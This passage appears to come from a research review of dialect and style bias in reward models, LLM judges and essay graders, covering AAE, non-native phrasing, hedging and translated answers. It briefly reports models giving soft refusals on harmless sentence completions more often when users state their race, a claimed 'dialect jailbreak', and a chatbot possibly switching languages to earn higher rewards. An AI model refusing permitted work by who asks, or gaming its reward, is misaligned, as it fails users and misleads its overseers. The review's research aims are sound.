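This problem therefore doesn't affect Mire's accuracy results or reply test. It also doesn't affect the human-written pairs, since both versions had the same empty prompt. It may affect the overall score gap on converted text. The values for that gap match neither of the fixed-prompt comparisons, so Mire and colleagues probably changed the prompt along with the response. The reply test is the better evidence of a penalty on how a chatbot writes.

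Yang's gaps are real properties of the ten networks, even though the preference data didn't determine them. They could affect training that stops short of the exact solution, for instance by making the updates noisier. Developers can remove such offsets, and Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier projects that did so by shifting the rewards to average zero for every prompt.

A prompt's dialect can do more harm if it changes the difference between two replies' scores. A reward model might score a careful medical answer higher than a careless one when the question is in SAE, but lower when the same question is in AAE. Yang's main test can't detect this because it scores only one reply to each problem. A researcher would have to score the same two replies after both versions of the prompt and compare the score differences.

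The offset matters when someone uses a score on its own. Suppose a developer keeps only conversations that score above 2.3 as examples for later training. In the invented table, the SAE reply about bread scores 2.4 after the SAE question and 2.2 after the AAE question. The developer would keep the first conversation and discard the second, although the answer is identical. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a reward score needs separate calibration before anyone uses it as a measure of confidence, for example to decide whether a response is safe enough to send.

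Different preference data could determine the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require labellers to compare replies to the same prompt. If they compared an answer to an AAE question with an answer to an SAE question, the data would contain information about the relative level of the two prompts. A gap between prompts would then reflect the labellers' judgments, including any prejudice about who was asking.

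### Evidence that is still missing

Neither study includes preference pairs that AAE speakers wrote. Mire and colleagues call for a dataset of such pairs, with prompts and replies in the form that reward models normally score and a record of which reply AAE speakers prefer. Without one, researchers have to assume that people who preferred one SAE response to another would still prefer it after a program converted both to AAE. For some RewardBench items, nobody stated a preference even between the original responses, because the benchmark's makers paired a strong model's response with a weak model's and counted the strong model's as better.

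A new dataset would also need pairs in which neither text is a translation of the other. Two fluent writers could work from the same notes, one in AAE and one in SAE, and AAE speakers could check that the answers contain the same information. A third version, with the SAE answer reworded in SAE, would show how much of any accuracy gap comes from rewording alone.

All 27 reward models in the two studies are public. They differ considerably in the values they reward and in how they treat dialect, so they are a poor guide to any particular company's private model. Yang notes that training inside closed commercial systems may widen or narrow the gaps. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots could easily run Mire's reply test on their own reward models, since repeating all of Mire's experiments takes fewer than 50 hours on a graphics processor. Outsiders can test only the finished chatbot,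 whose behavior also depends on its pretraining, instructions and every other stage of training.

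## Paired-text tests of LLM judges and automated graders

Reward models usually receive only a prompt and a reply, so developers have to change how a model is trained to make it disregard dialect. An LLM judge also receives instructions, and adding a line that tells it to ignore style takes almost no effort. The main tests of judges use informal English, non-native phrasing, hedged wording and translations rather than AAE, so their results apply to dialect only by analogy.

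### Telling a judge to ignore style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, set 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing, and wrote a correct answer to each in standard academic English. They then wrote three more versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. For one mathematics answer, the informal version had "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides" and the non-native version had "2x is becoming 8". Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the 60 originals and 180 rewrites out of 10. The prompt instructed them to judge only the content, with the line "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English" and a similar one about grammar, spelling and writing style.

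The essays lost marks anyway.

| Rewritten essays | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six of these losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the only significant loss was also the largest, at 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in mathematics answers marked by Qwen. Both models gave near-perfect marks to most of the mathematics answers, so a correct solution apparently earned a high score regardless of wording.

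Llama's penalty on informal essays was nearly uniform, which helps explain its very large d of 4.25. The marks were whole numbers, so an average loss of 1.90 with that d means at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. Llama seems to have applied almost the same penalty regardless of what an essay argued.

The instruction did not remove the penalty, but it may have reduced it. Jadhav and colleagues never had the models mark the essays without the instruction, so the informal essays might otherwise have lost three points. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models associate informality with poor work too deeply for a prompt to override, but their experiment can't establish that.

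The informal essays also may not have been as good as the originals. It is easy to check that two versions of a solution contain the same steps, but an argument depends more on its exact wording. Changing "many commuters would save time" to "everyone'd save loads of time", for instance, changes the claim. Jadhav and colleagues tried to keep the content the same, but they report no outside check of the rewrites. They also gave each question a single human score rather than marking each version, so we don't know what score a teacher following the same instruction would have given the informal essays. Twenty essays per condition are enough to detect a loss of this size, but they are a narrow sample because one team wrote them all.

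### Native-like and non-native-like research papers

A much larger experiment found almost no penalty for non-native style. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways. The native-like version had more varied vocabulary, phrases and sentence structures, and the non-native-like version had less varied ones. Both had to be fully grammatical and fit for publication. A third made claims confidently, and a fourth hedged them with words such as *appears* and *may*. Six language models then reviewed one version at a time and gave each an overall rating from 1 to 10.

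The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher rating. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewer | Native-like higher | Non-native-like higher | Confident higher | Hedged higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 40 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33 | 32 | 36 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 | 24 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
| Qwen3 VL | 19 | 17 | 36 | 10 |
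| GLM-4.7 | 37 | 34 | 55 | 19 |

None of the differences between native-like and non-native-like versions was statistically significant. The reviewers may have disregarded this aspect of style, or the two versions may have been too similar to tell apart, since about two thirds of the sentences in the non-native-like versions were identical to the originals.

To check that the reviewers could distinguish the two versions, Macharla Vasu and colleagues ran a positive control, a test designed to produce the effect they were looking for. They took 126 of the papers and told the reviewers to "place substantial weight on the linguistic style". GPT-5.5 then rated the native-like version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native-like one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.9 for Gemma 3 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These four models could therefore distinguish the versions, so their similar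 ratings in the main test mean that they gave the difference little weight. Qwen3 VL and GLM-4.7 showed no significant preference even in the control, so their results in the main test are less informative.

The control doesn't show that the rewrites resemble what non-native researchers write. In the control, reviewers were also prompted to consider the "sophistication" of the writing, and Claude Opus 5 had made the native-like versions more sophisticated by giving them a richer vocabulary.

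Under the ordinary prompt, four of the six reviewers gave the native-like versions higher marks for clarity, by ratios of 1.3 to 2.1, but their overall ratings hardly changed. A conference should want roughly this result, since ease of reading matters for a clarity mark and much less for a verdict on the research. Human reviewers may do worse. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali found preliminary evidence that academics rate the same abstract lower when it is in non-native-like English.

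### Confident and hedged wording

All six LLM reviewers preferred confident wording to hedged wording, by ratios ranging from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also gave the confident versions higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same.

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one. Some of these changes are noise, because a language model can give the same paper different ratings on different runs. When native-like and non-native-like versions were compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only one version of 16% of the papers, split almost evenly between the two. The number of changed decisions also depends on the threshold. Gemma 3 preferred confident wording by a ratio of 6.0 but almost never changed a decision, because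 its ratings averaged around 7 for both versions.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers reward confident rhetoric. Their own follow-up tests suggest instead that the reviewers mostly penalize heavy hedging. The hedged versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers rated the hedged versions below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the confident versions lower than the originals. (The rewriting instructions also removed every mention of an appendix, which may have cost the rewrites something.)

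Three of the reviewers also read versions in which a program had changed only particular words. Adding hedges to the confident papers lowered all three reviewers' ratings. Removing "boosters" such as *clearly* and *certainly* made a significant difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the hedged papers lowered ratings further, perhaps because a mix of certainty and doubt reads oddly.

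Whether a penalty for hedging is a bias is debatable. Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with a passage from their own paper, where "while preserving" the content became "while seeking to preserve" it. The second wording makes a weaker claim because it leaves open whether the content was preserved. The hedged versions also scored lowest of the four on an automatic check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1. A reviewer who reads *may* as a sign of weaker evidence is often right, since authors are supposed to use it that way. But the evidence in these papers had not changed, and a careful reviewer would look at the results rather than rely on the hedges.

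People disagree about how much a writer should hedge. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite research showing that native and non-native writers of English differ in the range and precision with which they express certainty. A reviewer that penalizes hedging could therefore affect the two groups unequally, even if it shows no preference between native-like and non-native-like vocabulary.

### Why the results on non-native style differ

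The two experiments differ most obviously in their texts. Jadhav and colleagues' non-native versions contained misused articles and prepositions, whereas Macharla Vasu and colleagues ruled out all errors. But errors can't be the whole explanation, because the essays with deliberate grammar and spelling errors lost the fewest marks, and those with informal language lost about three to four times as many. Distance from academic prose seems to matter more than correctness, and none of the ICLR rewrites moved far from academic prose.

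The task probably matters too, because a research paper gives the reviewer equations, tables and results to assess, while a short essay offers little besides its wording. In Jadhav and colleagues' data, the penalty almost disappeared where the models had a solution to check.

Newer models may also be better at separating content from style. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and most of the ICLR reviewers are much newer. But Gemma 3 came out only about three months after Llama 3.3 and showed no significant preference for native-like papers, so age alone is a weak explanation. The simplest way to tell these explanations apart would be to have the six ICLR reviewers grade the informal essays.

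The instructions don't explain the conflicting results. The ICLR reviewers showed no significant penalty for non-native style even without being told to ignore it, while Llama and Qwen penalized it despite instructions not to. Four of the ICLR reviewers responded strongly when the prompt told them to give style more weight. It may be easier to make a judge attend to style than to make it ignore style, but no experiment has tested both on the same judge and texts.

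### Essays by writers with different first languages

Real student essays avoid the problem of artificial rewrites, but they are not paired. Each has a different author, so researchers have to rely on human marks to decide which essays are equally good.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) used 5,592 essays by American school students, 561 of whom were not native English speakers. OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed each writer's first-language background from the essay in one session and scored the essay from 1 to 6 in a separate session.

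GPT-4o guessed language background correctly 82% of the time on average, but always answering "native" would have been right for 90% of the essays. GPT-4o beat that strategy on only one of the six essay topics.

When GPT-4o had correctly guessed a student's background, its scores differed from the human marks by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrong or was uncertain, the error was slightly smaller for non-native writers. The pattern varied by topic and reversed on at least two. One topic, distance learning, supplied two thirds of the non-native writers and so has a large influence on the total.

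Yang and colleagues don't say whether the larger error made scores too high or too low. The result also doesn't show that recognizing a writer's background caused the error. GPT-4o had no access to its earlier guess when it scored an essay, and the same unusual phrasing could have made the writer easier to identify and the essay harder to score.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3, with extra training on 480 essays marked by human examiners, to score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages. The public data report the examiners' ratings of these essays only as low, medium or high. Within each of these bands, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale that runs up to 5, the gap was 0.33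 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones.

These gaps could reflect real differences in quality, as Gayed acknowledges. The medium band covers marks from 2.5 to 3.5, and European writers probably cluster somewhat nearer the top of it, since the examiners placed 43% of the European group's essays in the high band but only 22% of the East Asian group's. If the marks within each group follow a bell curve, those shares imply a real gap of only about 0.1 points in the medium band, less than a third of the gap in the model's scores. Random error in the examiners' marks could explain some of the rest. This rough calculation suggests that the model penalizes something about the East Asian group's writing that the examiners didn't.

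The number of training essays from each language doesn't explain the pattern, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the 480 training essays (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The examiners' exact marks on the 12,100 essays would settle how much of the gap is bias, but the public collection doesn't include them.

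### Spoken answers

Models that process speech directly can respond to a speaker's accent as well as to the words, though what they infer about the speaker is separate from the rating they give. *VIBE* (2026), a test of speech models on real recordings, suggests that the size of any accent effect depends on the task. In a check on 24 speakers with different first languages, its measure of accent bias averaged 8.25 on an advisory task and 1.97 when the models reviewed a candidate, which is closer to grading. The ranking of models by accent bias was similar on a second set of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, so the differences between models are probably not specific to one group of speakers.

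### The same answer in different languages

In tests that pair texts with their translations, graders gave English the lowest scores in one study and judged it most accurately in two others. These findings are compatible because a grader's leniency (the general level of its scores) is separate from its accuracy.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) measured leniency using RewardBench and professional translations of it into 22 other languages. Four reward models and four LLM judges scored conversations in which the prompt and reply were in the same language. The reward models gave English the lowest average score of all 23 languages and gave Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew some of the highest. The LLM judges' average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Languages with less text on the web generally received higher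 scores, and the rank correlation between amount of web text and score was −0.81 for the reward models.

A grader can rank replies accurately in two languages and still accept far more of them in one than in the other. On safety prompts, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored the better reply above the worse one 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies but 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse reply treated that premise as true. It scored −4.51 in English and was rejected, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

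This matters a lot for safety filters but less for training chatbots. The prompt changed language along with the reply, so the gap may be an offset that applies to every reply to a prompt and cancels out in training. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* warns that a chatbot could learn to earn higher rewards by switching languages. Testing that would require scoring replies in different languages to the same prompt, which this experiment did not do. Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 61% on average, so a general shift in leniency explains much of the difference but not all of it.

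In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested accuracy and preference separately. Four LLM judges compared 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, scored 78.8% in English and 72.8% in Chinese, counting ties as half right. Changing the language altered between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts.

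Yin then had the four judges compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They called between 82% and 97.5% of these comparisons ties, and in the rest, all four picked Chinese more often than English. So the judges did not prefer English answers, even though they were less accurate in Chinese.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did find such a preference in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question. The seven judges they tested were generally most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between languages was smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering. Jadhav and colleagues found a similar pattern in the penalty for style.

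Researchers measured judges' language preference by putting the right and wrong answers in different languages, then swapping the languages. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and the wrong one is in Swahili, but 60% of the time when the languages are swapped. Its average accuracy is 75%, and the 30-point difference measures its preference for English. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

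| Study | What the grader had to do | Result for English |
|---|---|---|
| *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* | Score one reply, with the whole conversation in one language | Lowest average score from reward models |
| Yin | Choose between two answers in the same language | Highest accuracy |
| Yin | Choose between an English answer and its Chinese translation | Mostly ties, and the rest favour Chinese |
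| *Fairness or Fluency?* | Choose between a right and a wrong answer in the same language | Among the highest accuracies |
| *Fairness or Fluency?* | Choose between a right and a wrong answer in different languages | Most judges favour English if the question is in English |

The two results on preference may differ because Yin's paired answers had the same content, so a judge that understood both could call a tie. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, one answer was wrong, and a judge that read Swahili poorly might have picked the English answer because it could understand that one. Another possible reason is that Chinese has much more training text than Swahili or Yoruba.

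Studies disagree, however, about whether LLM judges are more lenient toward languages with little training text. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports that judges give these languages higher scores, but *Fairness or Fluency?* cites four earlier studies that found the opposite. The newer finding of higher scores held across eight graders and two additional judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. The explanation is less certain. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspect that graders apply a lower standard in languages they find hard to predict, and difficulty and reward were strongly correlated across languages (0.81).

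Within a single language, though, the link was often reversed. On chat prompts, replies that were harder for a model to predict mostly scored lower than other replies in the same language. So leniency toward Hindi or Hebrew is no reason to expect leniency toward an unfamiliar variety of English. The reward models in Mire and colleagues' study gave low scores to text converted into AAE, which fits the pattern within languages better than the pattern between them.

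## What models infer about a writer from dialect

A paired-text test measures how much the form of a text changes its score, but doesn't explain why. The grader may penalize the wording itself, or it may associate the wording with a certain kind of person and base the score partly on who seems to have written the text. Researchers have studied the second possibility mostly by asking language models about writers rather than by having them grade texts.

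### The matched-guise test

The method comes from social psychology. In 1960, Wallace Lambert and three colleagues had people listen to recordings in two languages and judge the speakers. In the strictest form of this matched-guise technique, one person makes both recordings without the listeners knowing, so differences between voices can't explain the ratings. Later researchers applied the technique to dialects. In an experiment by the linguist Sharese King, people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the speaker used AAE.

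Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the technique to language models. They put a text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to possible next words, such as *intelligent* or *lazy*. The prompt never mentions race. For $n$ matched pairs of texts, the association of a word $x$ with AAE is

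$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{AAE text } i)}{P(x \mid \text{SAE text } i)}$$

A positive value means the word is more probable after the AAE versions. If *lazy* has a probability of 2% after an AAE text and 1% after its SAE version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Probabilities of 0.002% and 0.001% would contribute the same amount, so a model can associate AAE strongly with *lazy* and still almost never produce the word.

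The matched data paired each of 2,019 tweets with the SAE version written by Groenwold's crowdworkers. Hofmann and colleagues also used unmatched tweets, because what people write about varies with dialect in real life. The results were broadly similar.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans chose words from a list to describe ethnic groups. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with African American English (AAE) included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. These three adjectives were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 studies.

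The paper concludes that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any researchers have recorded in people, but it compares two different measures. The Princeton participants picked the words they thought best described a group, while the models' top adjectives are those whose probability rose most between two versions of a text. Although the models' associations are plainly negative, it's hard to say whether they are worse than those of Americans in 1933.

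The same method also measured how the models match writers to jobs. On average, the models gave occupations a slightly lower probability after AAE texts than after SAE texts. The occupations most associated with AAE, such as cook, soldier and guard, tended to have less prestige than those most associated with SAE, such as psychologist and professor. The strength of an occupation's association with AAE accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

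In a third test, the models judged imaginary defendants, using a single text by each defendant as the only evidence. They favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For defendants already guilty of murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with SAE texts. These figures are evidence that an association can affect a choice between outcomes, but they don't estimate what would happen in a trial, because no court would decide a case this way.

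Hofmann and colleagues tested texts with random noise and texts in other dialects, and found that a general bias against unfamiliar English did not explain the stereotypes. Preliminary tests on Appalachian and Indian English did show similar but weaker biases, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. Each of the eight AAE features the team tested, including habitual *be* and the spelling *-in* for *-ing*, triggered the stereotypes on its own.

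### What preference training changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They measured how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2, when the prompt named African Americans and when it contained African American English (AAE) without naming them.

| What the model responded to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
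|---|---|---|
| The words "African Americans" or similar | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Preference training apparently led to a statistically significant improvement in what the model said about Black people when a prompt named them, but it did not significantly change the model's associations with African American English. The paper says this training "exacerbates" the gap between the two, which is true only because the overt statements improved. It also says that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but its comparison found no significant increase. The evidence comes from one pair of models, which may differ in ways other than this training.

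Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filtered data and collected preferences to remove the racism they knew about. They suggest that developers did nothing about dialect because few of them had thought of it. Kalluri told Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* that companies have "just gotten better at the things that they've been critiqued for." AAE is scarce in preference data, which fits this explanation.

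### Rating two versions side by side

Hofmann gave models one text at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs but had three newer models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The models rated each tweet alone, then both versions together.

When the models rated tweets alone, the SAE versions scored higher on the good traits and lower on the bad ones. Most of the gaps were small to moderate. Articulation had one of the largest, with d between about 0.6 and 0.7, and determination had the smallest, below 0.2. The prompt asked about the tweet's content rather than its writer, which makes this test closer to grading than Hofmann's. It also makes some of the gaps harder to call stereotypes, because a person with no prejudice might rate a tweet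 with *cus* and *feelin* as less articulate than its SAE version.

Showing both versions of a tweet together widened most of the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3, the effect size d grew by about 52% on average. This matters for LLM judges because they often choose between two replies. But other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase, and the setup may exaggerate it. When two tweets mean the same thing, they differ in almost nothing but dialect, and a model rating both may treat dialect as what it is meant to rate. Two job applicants or two chatbot replies would normally differ in substance too.

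Naming the dialect in the prompt reduced the gaps in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3 when they rated each tweet alone, but enlarged them in DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model when the two versions appeared together. This may be consistent with Hofmann's finding that overt bias is milder, although Kondapally and colleagues say it contradicts that finding. Hofmann's overt test named a group of people without showing the model any AAE, while this test added the label to AAE text. Telling an automated judge which dialect it is reading may therefore fail to reduce its bias, or even increase it. Sap's crowdworkers did become more lenient with such a label, but their instructions also explained what it implied about certain words.

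Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with counterfactual fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had originally given the SAE version. When the retrained model rated tweets alone, the average gap shrank for half the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. (The paper lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements in one place but reports in another that their gaps grew.) When the model rated both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

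An average can also hide unequal treatment of individual tweets. If one AAE tweet scores a point above its SAE version and another scores a point below, the average gap is zero, even though the model treated the two versions differently in both cases. Kondapally and colleagues also averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction, and concluded that disparities between individual pairs persisted after fine-tuning. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied more from run to run.

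### Housing judgements in four varieties

African American English (AAE) is associated with Black speakers and has low prestige, so comparing it with Standard American English can't separate the effects of race and prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji added two Nigerian varieties for this reason in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). Nigerian Standard English has prestige and mostly Black speakers. Many people stigmatize Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English", much as they do AAE.

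Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the study, which tested ten models with publicly available weights on 260 sentences, each written in all four varieties. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured the probabilities of adjectives such as *reliable* and *shady*. They chose housing partly because landlords in US telephone experiments offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black.

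All ten models penalized AAE and Nigerian Pidgin relative to SAE in all three settings. The models associated the two varieties with different groups of negative adjectives. If they were only reacting to nonstandard English, they would probably have used much the same adjectives for both, so Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models hold separate stereotypes about each.

Orji goes too far in saying that, because the four versions mean the same thing, any difference must come from dialect "and nothing else." Versions with the same meaning can still differ in formality or in how natural they sound, as the paired texts for reward models did. Pidgin is also far enough from SAE that a model might understand it less well.

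Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias appears in word probabilities rather than in the text a model produces, so ordinary tests of outputs will miss it. This is a good reason to look at probabilities, but also a reason for caution, because a bias that never reaches the output does no harm to the person who wrote the text. A grader outputs a score, which contains none of these adjectives.

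### Reading anger into AAE

Some graders are meant to judge the writer. Companies use emotion classifiers, for example, to analyse product reviews and monitor well-being. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Only Black annotators who spoke African American English (AAE) labelled the emotions in the tweets with many AAE features.

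SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of non-angry tweets that used a lot of African American English (AAE), compared with 25% of other non-angry tweets. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but still made it 2.8 times as often on AAE-heavy tweets as on the others, and it missed joy in them four times as often. A related model with extra training on folk tales and oral histories from many communities did only slightly better, wrongly detecting anger 2.6 times as often in AAE-heavy tweets.

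These tweets are not matched pairs, so the gap includes any difference in what people wrote. Swearing probably explains part of the gap. The classifiers' labels, like those of annotators who didn't speak AAE, correlated more strongly with the n-word and the suffix *-ass* than AAE speakers' labels did. Only one or two people labeled each AAE-heavy tweet, which also limits the evidence. AAE speakers marked anger more often than the other annotators did, so they weren't reluctant to see it, but the classifiers still labeled many tweets as angry that the AAE speakers had not.

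### Sounding Black and saying so

If models penalize AAE because it suggests that the writer is Black, a user who says "I'm Black" should fare at least as badly. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with stated identity by asking two models to complete sentence fragments from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of". Some prompts began with a line that stated the user's identity, sex and job. Others omitted that line and gave the instruction in AAE ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this") or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

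Of the two models, Qwen3-VL-8B never refused, while Gemma 3 12B often gave what Haq and Saldías call a soft refusal, usually a request for the full prompt instead of a completed sentence.

| Signal in the prompt | Soft refusals |
|---|---|
| User described as Black | 28.6% |
| User described as White | 20.0% |
| User described as Singaporean | 18.5% |
| Instruction in AAE | 5.3% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.7% |
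| Standard English, no description | 4.3% |

Most of the increase in soft refusals came from adding any description of the user. Describing the user as a White sales executive raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points, and changing *White* to *Black* added another 9. African American English (AAE) alone added 1 point. Haq and Saldías call the low rates for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. But the rate for AAE was slightly higher than for plain standard English, and a soft refusal that asks the user to finish a sentence fragment has little to do with safety. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright refusals.

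African American English (AAE) doesn't act as a weaker way of saying "I'm Black". In Hofmann's test, naming Black people produced flattering adjectives and AAE produced insulting ones. In Haq and Saldías's test, describing the user as Black led to worse service and AAE made little difference. The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the researcher measures. A model may associate certain wording with *lazy* without first guessing the writer's race. The evidence is narrow, because Haq and Saldías's test used one model and a single invented line of AAE, with the rest of the prompt in standard English. But it does mean that a developer can't test for dialect bias by changing the user's stated race, or remove it by hiding that race from the grader.

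### From an opinion of the writer to a score

These experiments make it credible that a low score is partly a judgement of the writer, but they don't show that any particular score was. The association between dialect and traits would also have to affect the model's answer to a different question, such as whether an explanation of why ice floats is correct. Kondapally and colleagues caution that their trait ratings do not translate directly into decisions.

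The best reason for doubt comes from reward models. Most of those that Mire and colleagues tested favoured the AAE versions in human-written pairs, even though most of the pairs were tweets on which Hofmann and Kondapally found negative associations. These were different models from Hofmann's and Kondapally's, but texts that draw negative adjectives from some models evidently don't always get low rewards from others.

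The effect of dialect also depends on whether the user or the chatbot wrote the text. When a user writes in African American English (AAE), a reward model's negative associations with the dialect would do the most harm in training if they changed which reply scored higher, for instance by favouring a simplified answer because the user seemed uneducated. A chatbot's reply in AAE could trigger the same associations, even though there is no human author to judge.

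A more direct test would give a grader the same answer in African American English with different information about its author, for example that a chemistry professor wrote it in a message to a friend. The penalty should shrink if it came from negative inferences about the writer, but barely change if it came from the grammar.

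## Disputed social norms in reward scores

Reward models score what a reply recommends as well as how it is worded. People disagree about conduct and values at least as openly as about dialect, and a score can favour one side even if no labeller intended it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They call this method exhaustive token search. Some of the models were built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Yang's test of isolated AAE tokens used nearly the same question. All the answers to a given question follow the same prompt, so the offsets that complicate comparisons between prompts cancel out.

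Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that two reward models trained by one developer on the same preference data favored different words. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology. "Agency" words concern individual achievement (*success*, *skills*), and "communion" words concern relationships (*love*, *friends*). They worded the question in 54 ways, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. If a model's scores favor friendship, *friends* should rank high when the question asks for the greatest thing and low when it asks for the worst.

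As answers to "greatest", the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for "worst". The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43). Both families gave communion words high scores. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

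A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as the greatest thing, while Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also ranked the words higher as the *worst* thing, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a value. The ranking clearly reversed only for words about care.

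### Tracing the difference to the base model

The same split appeared in the language models that the reward models are built on. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Llama and a small Gemma gave to agency and communion nouns, and found the split in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The mathematics of preference training allows this, because the log of the ratio of two models' probabilities is the reward that would turn one model into the other. Raw ratios give extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted each one by the token's average probability:

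$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,\log\frac{q}{p}$$

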